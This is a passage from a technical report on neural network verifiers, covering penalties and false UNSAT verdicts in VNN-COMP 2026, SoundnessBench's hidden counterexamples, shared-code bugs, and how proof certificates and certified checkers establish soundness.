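α,β-CROWN's single penalty compares with 3,164 queries solved, counting both verdicts. But the organisers' list covers "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. A penalty can therefore mean a false UNSAT verdict, or a SAT verdict whose counterexample was absent or failed the check. A false UNSAT verdict could put an unsafe network into use. A broken counterexample is a nuisance, but it misleads nobody who runs it.

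The tallies only partly distinguish wrong UNSAT answers from SAT answers given without a valid counterexample. If a tool is penalised on a query where the organisers accepted UNSAT from others, it must have returned SAT without a valid counterexample. If the query has a confirmed counterexample, the tool could have made either error.

Agate received 955 penalties, probably nearly all for invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The tallies are consistent with this, since Agate got no credit for a SAT verdict on any benchmark. Penalties for invalid counterexamples provide little evidence about whether Agate is sound.

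The other twelve tools received 180 penalties and credit for 12,948 UNSAT verdicts. At least two of the 180 penalties were for failed counterexamples. ACAS Xu has 47 queries with known counterexamples and ACT solved 46 of them, so at most one of ACT's three penalties there can be for a false UNSAT verdict. If the remaining 178 penalties were all for false UNSAT verdicts, 1.4% of the UNSAT verdicts these tools returned would be false. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT together received one penalty, of unknown kind, and credit for 5,515 UNSAT verdicts. These figures include only the errors that somebody detected.

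NeuralSAT's 94 penalties may also overstate the problem. The tool came second in 2025, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same version of its code as the 2026 report. Before the 2026 contest, the organisers tightened the check on counterexamples, which now rejects any input even slightly outside the permitted range. Some of the penalties may therefore be for counterexamples that would have passed in 2025.

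ACT's record is more worrying. The distribution-shift benchmark tests whether a digit classifier still works when a second network distorts the images. Of its 72 properties, 64 are true and eight are false. ACT got all 64 true ones right, found a counterexample to one of the false ones, and was penalised on the other seven. For those seven, it either returned UNSAT or produced invalid counterexamples. It produced 585 valid counterexamples on safeNLP without a penalty, so a general fault in how it writes them seems unlikely. This makes ACT's perfect score on the vision transformers harder to accept.

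SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and returns UNSAT if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. It does not try to prove these verdicts, and its developer, Sarthak Das, calls them "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited 204 of them and penalised the tool only twice. On a benchmark of networks that generate road images, SobolBox got credit for nine UNSAT verdicts, more than any tool that tries to prove its answers.

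A verifier can therefore have a low error count without having any proofs. NNV's clean record calls for similar caution because NNV has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the tallies do not show which verdicts came from that method.

### Problems with known answers

A direct way to test a verifier's soundness is to give it properties known to be false. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built one such benchmark, SAT ReLU, from logical formulas. Each formula joins clauses such as "x1 or x2 or x3" and is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables, and turned each into a small network.

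The translation works because ReLUs can evaluate logical clauses. For the clause "x1 or x2 or x3", where each variable is 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) is 1 when the clause is false (all three are 0) and 0 otherwise. A layer of these terms can detect whether any clause is false. A separate part of the network rules out inputs between 0 and 1. The query then has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

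In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly. The counterexamples are easy to find, which makes this a weaker test than it looks. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples even though they proved none of the 50 true properties. A verifier that finds a counterexample in its opening attack does not run its bounding code, where most soundness errors would be.

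In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore hid the counterexamples. They built 26 small networks of nine designs, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each network they generated 20 random inputs with random labels, each surrounded by a box of permitted changes. In ten of the boxes they picked a random point near the edge and trained the network to misclassify it, but to classify everything else in all 20 boxes correctly. The other ten boxes had no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

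These training goals conflict, and ordinary methods failed to reconcile them, but the researchers succeeded with two changes. They stopped increasing the network's error on the chosen point once it reached a small margin, because a large error is easier for an attack to find. They also trained each network against the attacks from the last 300 rounds of training, not only the latest. When they used only the latest attack in four of the settings, no counterexample stayed hidden.

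Zhou and colleagues then attacked every planted query from 1,000 random starting points, taking 5,000 steps from each, and ran a standard suite of other attacks. They discarded any query where an attack succeeded, which left 206 of 260. The remaining counterexamples lie in very thin regions. In one network, the average distance from a planted point to a correctly classified input was 0.00026, in a box that extends 0.5 in each direction.

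Any UNSAT verdict on these 206 queries is a false proof. The team tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs on two of the four networks that use average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image by its mean. On one of these networks, both "proved" all nine planted queries when splitting on neurons.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" all ten planted queries on a network with the tanh activation function, and 19 of 20 on the vision transformers.
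- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could process the vision transformers.

No tool gave a false proof on ReLU networks without pooling or attention, which account for 137 of the planted queries. This is good evidence that the most widely used part of these programs is reliable. PyRAT also gave no false proofs on the average-pooling and tanh networks, but that is weaker evidence because it proved none of the ordinary queries there either.

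The researchers also measured the benchmark's sensitivity by deliberately introducing faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When they shrank the verifiers' bounds, the first false proof appeared only after a reduction of 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When they made the verifiers discard some of the new cases at each step of branch and bound, the benchmark exposed no errors until the share discarded reached 38% to 45%. A verifier that silently dropped a third of its cases would therefore have passed on all four networks tested. The benchmark can detect large errors, but a clean result doesn't rule out smaller ones.

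Verifiers also eventually find hidden counterexamples. VNN-COMP 2026 included a SoundnessBench set of 60 queries, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them and Vibecheck for 39, so for these two tools most of the queries no longer test the bounding code. The set is a better test of CORA, which found no counterexamples but returned 14 UNSAT verdicts, as many as the best tools, without a penalty. The organisers still relied on rival tools to expose errors on this benchmark, but say they will explore scoring against known answers where these exist.

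Researchers are still finding new errors in verifiers. In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built queries whose answers follow from mathematical analysis. They found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in widely used verifiers.

### Shared code and shared errors

The false proofs on average pooling came from a single mistake in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN. It treated every average-pooling layer as if its window size equalled its stride, which is how far the window moves between one average and the next. Designers often make the two equal so that the windows tile the image, but a 3-by-3 window can also move one pixel at a time, and neighbouring averages then share pixels. When window size and stride differed, auto_LiRPA gave no warning and computed bounds that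 did not hold for the network.

NeuralSAT uses the same library, so it had the same bug. Both were leading tools from different universities, and on an average-pooling network each would have appeared to confirm the other's false result. The α,β-CROWN team had entered the version with the bug in VNN-COMP 2024. Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases, the library's developers corrected the assumption, and both verifiers incorporated the fix.

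Agreement between verifiers is much weaker evidence when they share code. If two verifiers each err independently on 1% of false properties, both will be wrong on one in 10,000. If the errors come from a shared library, both will be wrong on one in 100, and the second tool adds nothing. Running the same tool again does not help either. α,β-CROWN repeated its false proofs involving average pooling with each of five random seeds.

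It can be hard to know how much code two tools share. SuperSimple, the baseline entrant in 2026, also builds on auto_LiRPA. Six of the thirteen entrants can call Gurobi, a closed-source commercial optimiser. The new standard parsers for VNN-LIB 2.0 should reduce disagreements about what a query means, but a bug in a parser that many tools adopt could affect them all without causing any disagreement.

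Marabou's error in 2023 also involved outside software. Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a vision transformer benchmark at that year's competition, and no tool found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause remains unknown.

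ACT got its perfect score in 2026 on the same benchmark. ACT may have better methods, and it also compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network, which should catch some soundness bugs. But the last perfect score that stood out in this way was wrong, and the benchmark has no known counterexamples that could expose a second mistake. ACT did not enter the SoundnessBench track.

### The AI-written verifier

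Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed Vibecheck using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The program combines several established bounding methods with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new".

Vibecheck received no penalties in 2026 and had the top score, alone or shared, on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks. These included SAT ReLU, where it answered everything correctly, and SoundnessBench, where it beat α,β-CROWN only because α,β-CROWN received a single penalty. By this measure, this AI-written verifier is at least as reliable as programs that specialists have maintained for years.

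Vibecheck's results also provide some of the best available evidence about α,β-CROWN. On ten benchmarks, both tools settled every query and agreed each time, including on 965 UNSAT verdicts. Vibecheck's description does not mention auto_LiRPA, so the bounding code may be separate, but the description does mention Gurobi and slope optimisation in the style of α,β-CROWN. An AI model that has learned from public code might also reproduce a mistake in that code, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

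Vibecheck's record covers only one competition, and the queries on which it made no mistakes are the kind its developers could test against. Bugs in rarely used layers might not have shown up yet, since such bugs took years to show up in auto_LiRPA.

### What an unchecked UNSAT verdict is worth

The false proofs whose circumstances are known mostly involve average pooling with an unusual stride, tanh, or attention layers. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to any single result, because a verifier may be right thousands of times on ReLU networks and still wrongly report that every false property holds for a network with one unusual layer.

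For a network of standard ReLU layers, an UNSAT verdict from one of the leading tools is very probably correct, especially if a tool with separate bounding code agrees. That level of confidence is enough to compare training methods or decide where to look for faults. The evidence is much weaker when the network has a new type of layer, the verdict depends on a recently added feature, or no other tool can reproduce the result.

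The competition record is weaker evidence still when someone has a reason to want a false proof. Competition queries mostly have either no counterexample or one that an attack can find, so they offer few chances to catch an unsound verifier. Zhou and colleagues obtained false proofs by training networks with hidden counterexamples, without targeting any particular verifier's bugs. If an attacker did target those bugs, verifiers would probably be wrong more often than they were in the competition.

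The organisers could reduce the uncertainty by reporting false UNSAT verdicts separately from failed counterexamples, scoring known-answer problems against the known answers, and replacing planted counterexamples each year before tools are adapted to find them. But any set of test queries can only sample a verifier's behaviour, and SoundnessBench missed small faults that researchers had inserted deliberately. The organisers want verifiers eventually to supply proofs, because someone has to check the reasoning behind a particular UNSAT verdict to establish whether it is right.

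## How a proof certificate is made, checked and paid for

A verifier reaches an UNSAT verdict by dividing a query into cases and ruling out every one. A proof certificate lists the cases and gives a reason for each that a much simpler program can check. (A barrier certificate, by contrast, is a function that helps prove a controlled system safe.) For a ReLU network, the reason can be a short list of numbers. Once the verifier has fixed the signs of enough neurons, it can rule out a case using only linear equations and inequalities, and when a system of these has no solution, there is always a simple witness that proves it.

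### The Farkas lemma

The worked example was the network y = |x1 − x2|, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and the property that y stays below 1.5. In the case x1 ≥ x2 the output is x1 − x2, so a counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

- x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5, because it breaks the property;
- x1 ≤ 1, which is the same as −x1 ≥ −1;
- x2 ≥ 0.

Multiplying each of the three inequalities by 1 and adding them cancels everything on the left and leaves 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5 on the right. The result, 0 ≥ 0.5, is false, so no input satisfies all three. The multipliers 1, 1, 1 are a complete certificate for this case. The case x1 < x2 has the same certificate, with x1 and x2 exchanged.

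The Farkas lemma is the general form of this argument. A system of linear inequalities

a_i · x ≥ b_i, for i = 1, …, m,

has no solution exactly when there are multipliers λ_1, …, λ_m, none of them negative, such that

λ_1 a_1 + … + λ_m a_m = 0 and λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_m b_m > 0.

If the system also contains equations, their multipliers can have either sign.

One direction of the lemma is easy to prove, because any solution would satisfy every inequality and therefore their weighted sum, but that sum is 0 ≥ some positive number. A checker relies only on this direction. The verifier also relies on the converse, which is harder to prove and guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every impossible linear case. Finding the multipliers takes a solver for linear problems, but a checker needs only multiplication and addition to verify them, with at most one multiplier per constraint.

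### Marabou's proof tree

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) uses the lemma to build certificates for whole queries. It works with Marabou, which represents a network by separate variables for each neuron's input and output, linear equations that connect the layers, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and a list of ReLUs. Marabou first ignores the ReLUs and runs Simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems, on the equations and bounds. If they have no solution, the verdict is UNSAT. If Simplex finds a solution that also obeys the ReLUs, it is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks a ReLU, splits on the sign of its input and repeats the procedure for both cases.

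The proof tree is a record of this search. Each inner node holds a split, and each leaf holds the multipliers that rule out one case. Marabou gets these multipliers with little extra computation. Simplex adds multiples of equations to one another, so Marabou only has to track how much of each original equation has gone into each new one. When an equation contradicts the bounds, the multipliers recorded for it are the certificate for that case.

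The bounds need no multipliers of their own in this format. In the worked example, the equations for the case x1 ≥ x2 combine to x1 − x2 − y = 0. The checker finds the largest possible value of the left-hand side by setting each variable with a positive coefficient to its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient to its lower bound. With x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y = 1.5, that value is −0.5, so the left-hand side can never equal 0.

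Marabou also tightens bounds between splits, often thousands of times in one run. Storing a separate proof for every tightening would use too much memory, so for bounds that follow from linear equations, Marabou keeps one list of multipliers per bound and overwrites it whenever the bound improves. The current bound can be derived directly from this list and the bounds at the start of the case, so memory use does not grow with the number of tightenings.

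Some bound tightenings depend on the ReLU itself, and multipliers alone cannot justify them because ReLU is not linear. Marabou stores these tightenings as lemmas. Suppose it splits the worked example on the ReLU with input x1 − x2 and takes the side where this input is at least 0. The linear equations then imply that the other ReLU's input, x2 − x1, is at most 0. A ReLU outputs 0 for any such input, so the lemma sets this output to 0. Without the lemma, the bounds would still allow that output to be as large as 1 and y to be as large as 2, so Marabou would have to split again, and the tree would have three leaves instead of two.

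The checker reads the query and the tree, and then does the following:

1. It confirms that the root of the tree matches the query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, and updates the bounds for each branch.
3. For each lemma, it confirms that the multipliers justify the bound from which the lemma starts, and that the rule is on a list fixed in advance.
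4. At each leaf, it computes the weighted sum and confirms that its largest possible value is negative.

The checker does no searching and no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. It would also catch the silently discarded cases that SoundnessBench missed, because a missing branch fails the second step.

Isac and colleagues tried this on 180 queries about ACAS Xu, of which Marabou reported 113 as UNSAT. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 queries, so 97 of the 113 certificates passed in full. The researchers then gave the rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one in under 20 seconds. All 113 UNSAT verdicts were therefore right, although 16 certificates were faulty. A rejected certificate is a reason to recheck a few small cases and does not mean that the network is unsafe.

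Writing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually much quicker than solving the query. The true overhead was probably higher, because the researchers had to switch off several bound-tightening methods that did not yet support proof production. They left Marabou's preprocessing on, but it runs before proof production starts, so the certificate does not justify its simplifications.

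### Why the first checker left a doubt

This checker was written in C++ as part of Marabou, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it computes with floating-point numbers. The check at each leaf depends on whether a sum is negative, and rounding can change the sign of a sum close to 0. For example, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 is 0, but ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives about −0.00000000000000003. A checker that tested only the sign would accept this as a contradiction.

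Such an error is unlikely to do harm by accident, since most leaves probably have a margin larger than the error. It matters more if an attacker is looking for a false proof, because they can aim for a leaf where the sum is almost 0. The C++ code could also contain ordinary bugs. Checking with this program is still much better than not checking, but it means trusting a small unproved program instead of a large one.

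### What the Imandra checker proves about itself

A checker written in the proof assistant Imandra avoids both problems, because it computes exactly and people can prove theorems about the code that runs. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) described an early design with several checking modes that balanced reliability against speed. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues then completed a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

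Their main theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query at its root has no solution. They prove it by induction on the tree. At a leaf, they use the easy direction of the Farkas lemma, whose proof in Imandra takes nearly 200 lines, including supporting lemmas. At a split, they prove that every solution of the parent query also satisfies the bounds of at least one of the two branches. A solution at the root would therefore also be a solution at some leaf, but the leaf's multipliers show that none exists there.

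The tests used networks with 137 ReLUs that predict collisions between two vehicles, and robot controllers with 32 ReLUs. Excluding proofs larger than 5 MB reduced the set from 506 proofs to 456. The Imandra checker and the C++ checker both accepted all 456.

| Average time per query | Vehicle collisions | Robot controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the answer | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
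| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

An exact check took between four and five times as long as finding the answer. It was roughly 900 times slower than the C++ checker on the robot controllers and 8,000 times slower on the vehicle networks. Exact arithmetic accounts for only part of this slowdown. The Imandra checker also stores its data in simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow, and most entries are zeros that a better data structure would skip. Desmartin and colleagues expect that changing this could make the checker much faster.

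The theorem leaves several things uncovered:

- The checker can process lemmas that tighten bounds through a ReLU, but nobody has proved that part sound. The researchers switched these lemmas off in the tests, although Marabou needs them for larger networks.
- It covers only ReLU networks. Other functions made of straight pieces should be fairly easy to add, but Marabou writes no proofs for the approximations it uses on curved functions such as tanh.
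- It is about the query after Marabou has turned it into equations and bounds. If the translation from the network file is wrong, the checker can correctly accept a proof about the wrong network.

The restriction to piecewise-linear functions matters because the false proofs that Zhou and colleagues found were on networks with average pooling, tanh or attention. Average pooling is linear, so certificates could in principle have exposed that bug, but Marabou had no certificates for tanh or attention.

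### A format for other verifiers

Marabou's certificates do not help people who use a faster tool. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two leading verifiers that run on graphics processors, did not produce certificates until Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer modified both for *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its organisers still aim to do so in the longer term.

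Nearly all leading verifiers use branch and bound, and the format that Duong and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 takes advantage of this. A certificate lists the leaves of the search tree and, for each leaf, only which neurons are on and which are off. The worked example would need just two lines, one for the case where the ReLU with input x1 − x2 is on and one for the case where it is off. The files contain no multipliers or weights, so they are compact and people can read them.

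The checker has to do more work as a result. It confirms that the leaves form a complete tree, then builds an exact description of the network for each leaf and uses the commercial optimiser Gurobi to check whether any input satisfies it. If a leaf leaves many neurons undecided, Gurobi has to do its own search. In principle, a certificate could be a single leaf with no neurons decided, and the checker would then have to solve the entire query.

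The two verifiers divide the work differently. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports that NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves, and the problems at those leaves had about 600 undecided neurons. The proofs from α,β-CROWN had 230 leaves with about 410. More leaves with easier problems may be better for checking, because a computer can check the leaves in parallel.

The experiments covered 400 true properties of 16 networks, which had up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters. NeuralSAT and the new checker together finished 363 within 1,000 seconds each. Marabou and its own checker finished 70, including only one of the 200 on convolutional networks. Most of that gap probably reflects the speed of the verifiers rather than the checkers. The checkers can be compared more fairly on 54 problems that Marabou had verified, where the longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's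 checker and 38 seconds with the new one. Across different verifiers and settings, the new checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs it received.

Much of this speed comes from optimisations. The checker looks for neurons whose sign cannot change, which simplifies the problem Gurobi has to solve. After ruling out a leaf, it also tries to rule out the parent node, and if that works, it can skip the rest of the branch. Together, these two optimisations raised the number of solved problems by 46%.

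The new checker is about 800 lines of Python, compared with about 20,000 lines for each of the two verifiers. But its trusted base also includes Gurobi, which computes in floating point. The connection between Gurobi and Marabou is the suspected cause of the false results in 2023. The checker also computes bounds on the neurons, and a bound that is too tight could exclude a real counterexample.

The algorithm has a correctness proof on paper. The code was tested with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program. The test used a simplified version of about 100 lines that assumed Gurobi was right, and CrossHair confirmed 58 paths before it reached its time limit. This testing is useful, but it gives a much weaker guarantee than the theorem about the Imandra checker. For now, users have to choose between a checker with a strong guarantee for small networks and one with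 a weaker guarantee for larger networks.

Another way to avoid formats that only one tool can use is to adopt one from outside the field. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in Alethe, a format designed for SMT solvers. Alethe already has checkers whose developers have no connection to the verifier.

### Proofs for approximations

Fast verifiers rely on approximations, which a certificate must also justify. This looks feasible for linear bounds. In the worked example, the linear bounds on the two ReLUs gave y ≤ 1 without any splitting. Combined with y ≥ 1.5, this gives 0 ≥ 0.5, so the bounds supply the Farkas multipliers. The checker would only need to confirm that each bounding line lies above the graph of its ReLU. Because ReLU is convex, checking both ends of the input range is enough. Bounds on curved functions are harder to justify,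 and a large network needs a great many of these checks.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) considers a different approximation, in which the verifier replaces the network with a smaller one. The tool CORA removes neurons with similar output ranges and adds an interval to the next layer to cover everything they could have contributed. In the paper's example, three neurons have outputs in the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and the next neuron multiplies them by 1, 1 and −5. Their total contribution is between −0.55 and −0.45, so this interval can replace all three.

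The certificate has two parts. One proves that the smaller network satisfies the property, and an existing tool such as Marabou can write it. The other proves that the smaller network covers every output of the original, so the property also holds for the original. A program checks this second part by repeating the interval calculation for each layer, without having to work out which neurons to merge.

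This could extend certificates to more verifiers and also make them smaller, because the main proof would be about a network with fewer neurons. A verifier could search for a suitable small network without writing any proofs and produce the certificate only at the end. But Elboher and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress and have not yet implemented or measured the method. The saving is hard to predict because a very small network may be too imprecise to prove the property.

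### Why some proofs must be long

The certificate for a single leaf is short, but the number of leaves can double with every undecided ReLU, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Lemmas and better splitting reduce the number of leaves, but probably no format will keep every certificate short.

The reason comes from complexity theory. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short witness that a computer can check quickly. Here, the witness is a counterexample. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a witness. Because finding a counterexample is NP-complete, a format that gave every UNSAT verdict a short certificate would give every problem in NP short witnesses for its "no" answers. NP would then equal coNP, which nobody has proved and most researchers believe to be false.

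This applies to the worst queries, but many practical ones may have short proofs. A verifier that reaches UNSAT after a few splits has also found a short proof. A certificate generally records the steps the verifier took, so if the verifier finished in a reasonable time, the certificate is unlikely to be impossibly large, though it can still be too large for the computer's memory.

### Making proofs smaller

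In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran the proof-writing version of Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 16 GB of memory and five hours for each. It ran out of memory on 57 of them. Marabou stores every lemma when it derives it, before it is clear whether the proof will need it.

The remedy is to work backwards from each leaf that Marabou rules out. The multipliers at the leaf depend on particular bounds, some of which come from lemmas, and those lemmas depend on other bounds in turn. Once Marabou has finished with that part of the tree, it can delete any lemma that no leaf depends on, directly or indirectly.

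A further step drops lemmas that a leaf does not need, since many contradictions still hold with looser bounds. If the largest possible value of a leaf's sum is −2, and replacing a lemma's bound with the original one would raise it by 1, the sum stays negative and the leaf does not need the lemma. In the worked example, the lemma that the other ReLU's output is 0 has to stay, because without it the sum would rise from −0.5 to 0.5 and there would be no contradiction.

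The table gives averages over the queries that all versions solved, before and after minimisation with the version the researchers consider best. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers, and checking times are for the C++ checker.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Verification (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66 → 8.2 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 14 → 2.8 |
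| Digit classifier | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,847 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

Proofs shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking time fell by 30% to 88%. Verification took 7% to 20% longer, except on the wine classifier, where it was slightly faster. Checking had originally taken longer than verification on the digit classifier, which has seven layers of 250 ReLUs.

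On ACAS Xu, Marabou solved 123 queries without minimisation and 140 with the version in the table, which produced the smallest proofs. It solved 151, and never ran out of memory, with a simpler version that deletes unused lemmas but does not look for spare room.

Certificates might eventually save time as well. The multipliers at a leaf show which splits caused the contradiction. If only two of ten splits mattered, the verifier can skip every other case that contains the same two. SAT solvers, which check whether logical formulas can be satisfied, get much of their speed from this kind of learning, and Picid applies it to neural network verification. If it works well enough, it could save as much time as writing the proofs takes.

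### Whether every result can be checked

Checking proofs for small controllers takes little time. Marabou needs about half a second to verify a typical query about the robot navigation networks, and its C++ checker needs a tenth of a second to check the proof. Even the 27 seconds that Imandra takes are negligible for a network that will steer a physical machine, since the check happens once per property and not each time the network runs. Relying on an unchecked UNSAT verdict for such a network would therefore be hard to justify.

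ACAS Xu is close to the limit of what can be proved and checked this way. The best tools in VNN-COMP settle such queries within minutes, while the proof-producing version of Marabou left at least 29 of 180 unsolved after five hours, partly because it ran on a single processor. An exact check with Imandra would add between two hours and most of a day for the average proof, even after minimisation, if the Imandra checker were as much slower than the C++ checker as it was in its own tests. That may be acceptable for an aircraft system, but the proofs contain ReLU lemmas, which the Imandra theorem does not yet cover.

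The checker by Duong and colleagues makes routine checking possible for networks with a few thousand neurons, provided users are willing to rely on Gurobi. It does not yet support residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, though Duong and colleagues see adding support as a matter of engineering. Nobody has shown that certificates are practical for the largest networks in VNN-COMP or for vision transformers. ACT's unusual results on the transformers are an example of verdicts that need certificates but cannot yet get them.

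The overhead also depends on when the check takes place. Engineers who are still changing a network can use the fastest verifier and ignore certificates, because a false UNSAT verdict at that stage does little harm. Duong and colleagues suggest running the verifier again once the network is final, with settings that produce proofs that are easier to check. The overhead then falls only on the last run, which is the only one whose verdict people outside the project need to believe.

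## Proving the verifier correct once instead of checking every result

Certificates add work to every query, and nobody has yet made them practical for vision transformers or the largest image classifiers. The alternative is to prove a theorem about the verifier itself:

for every network f, input set C and score h, if the verifier returns UNSAT, then h(f(x)) > 0 for all x in C.

Proving a verifier correct is much harder than establishing a single verdict, because the proof has to cover every network, including ones that nobody has trained yet. It has to show that the method is mathematically sound and that the code implements it correctly. Researchers have made good progress on the mathematics but have verified the code only for simple tools.

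### Proving the bounding rules

Bounding methods usually come with a soundness proof on paper, which takes an expert a long time to write. A small change to the method can invalidate the proof. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates these proofs, using "certifier" to mean a verifier that computes bounds. Its program, ProveSound, reads a description of the certifier in a small language named ConstraintFlow. The description lists the bounds that the certifier keeps for each neuron and, for each type of operation, gives a rule for computing a neuron's bounds from those of its inputs.

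A rule is sound if correct bounds on the inputs always lead to correct bounds on the output. If every rule is sound, then by induction over the layers, the bounds at the last layer are correct for any network built from the operations the rules cover. ProveSound can therefore check each rule on a fragment containing only the neurons that rule involves, instead of on a whole network. It treats the fragment's weights and bounds as unknowns and makes no assumptions about how the rest of the network is connected. The SMT solver Z3 then searches for values that satisfy the input bounds but violate the output bounds.

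Take the upper line for an unstable ReLU, whose input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and a counterexample would be a point where ReLU(z) lies above it. If z ≤ 0, ReLU(z) is 0, and the line is not below 0 because z ≥ l. If z > 0, the line exceeds ReLU(z) by

u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = l(z − u)/(u − l).

This is never negative, since neither l nor z − u is positive and the denominator is positive. The argument works for all values of l and u, so it covers every unstable ReLU in every network.

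Stepping back through the layers to the inputs is harder to verify this way because the number of steps depends on the network. Here the user has to supply an invariant, a statement that should stay true throughout. ProveSound checks that it holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

Singh and colleagues verified rules from seven published certifiers, including interval bounds and CROWN, the linear-bound method that α,β-CROWN builds on. They also verified several new designs, including SymPoly, which allows the lower line for an unstable ReLU to have any slope from 0 to 1. A single proof covers every slope in that range, so nobody has to trust how α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes as long as it keeps them within it.

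Z3 proved CROWN's ReLU rule correct in 1.5 seconds and its rule for weighted sums in about 15 minutes. The proofs apply to networks with any number of layers but only up to a chosen width, which was 2,048 neurons per layer in the main experiments and 8,192 in the largest. That is wide enough for most networks that verifiers can handle today.

The only errors ProveSound found were those the researchers had randomly inserted to test it. They report no mistake in a published method, which fits the fact that the known causes of false UNSAT verdicts are mostly in the code. ProveSound verified CROWN's rule for average pooling in less than half a second, but this proof could not have exposed the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, because the library applied the correct rule to the wrong groups of pixels.

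The proofs leave other gaps. They cover the bounds but not branch and bound, so a verifier could silently drop cases even if every rule it uses is proven. ConstraintFlow can express rules for tanh and sigmoid, but checking them may be undecidable, meaning no algorithm is guaranteed to settle every such query. When Z3 finds no counterexample to a rule, its answer is itself an unchecked UNSAT verdict.

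### A network defined inside a proof assistant

A network's meaning may change when engineers export it from the training program to a file, and again when a verifier reads the file. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining the network inside the proof assistant Lean. The system represents the network as a graph of operations, each with one fixed definition, and uses that graph to run the network, train it and compute bounds.

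The same graph can be evaluated over different kinds of numbers. With real numbers, the network y = |x1 − x2| from the worked example gives 1 for the input (1, 0), and with intervals it gives the range from 0 to 2 for the whole unit square. George and colleagues proved in Lean, again by induction over the graph, that the interval result always contains the real-number result. TorchLean also computes linear bounds in the style of CROWN, but not every operation has machine-checked rules yet.

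Two central parts of α,β-CROWN are still missing: the full optimisation of its slopes and other parameters, and the branch-and-bound search. George and colleagues describe both as ongoing work. For now, an external tool can do the optimisation and export its slopes, split conditions and bounds, and a Lean program checks these by repeating the calculation. This is again certificate checking, with the network's definition and the checker in the same system.

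When George and colleagues wrote their paper, Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, could not reason about Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers. They therefore defined 32-bit arithmetic in Lean bit by bit, including rounding, infinities and signed zeros. They proved that each basic operation gives the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows. Lean 4.34.0 has since added logical models of floating-point numbers, which *FloatLib* (2026), a library of verified arithmetic, lists among its sources. It remains an assumption that a particular processor follows these definitions.

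TorchLean's bounds are still much weaker than those of specialised tools. On 30 queries about a small digit classifier, its interval bounds proved none and its linear bounds proved six. An external version of α-CROWN, which optimises slopes but does not split, proved 13 in less time. George and colleagues call the six results "Lean-verified", but the calculation used Lean's fast built-in numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel did not check.

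### A certifier verified down to its code

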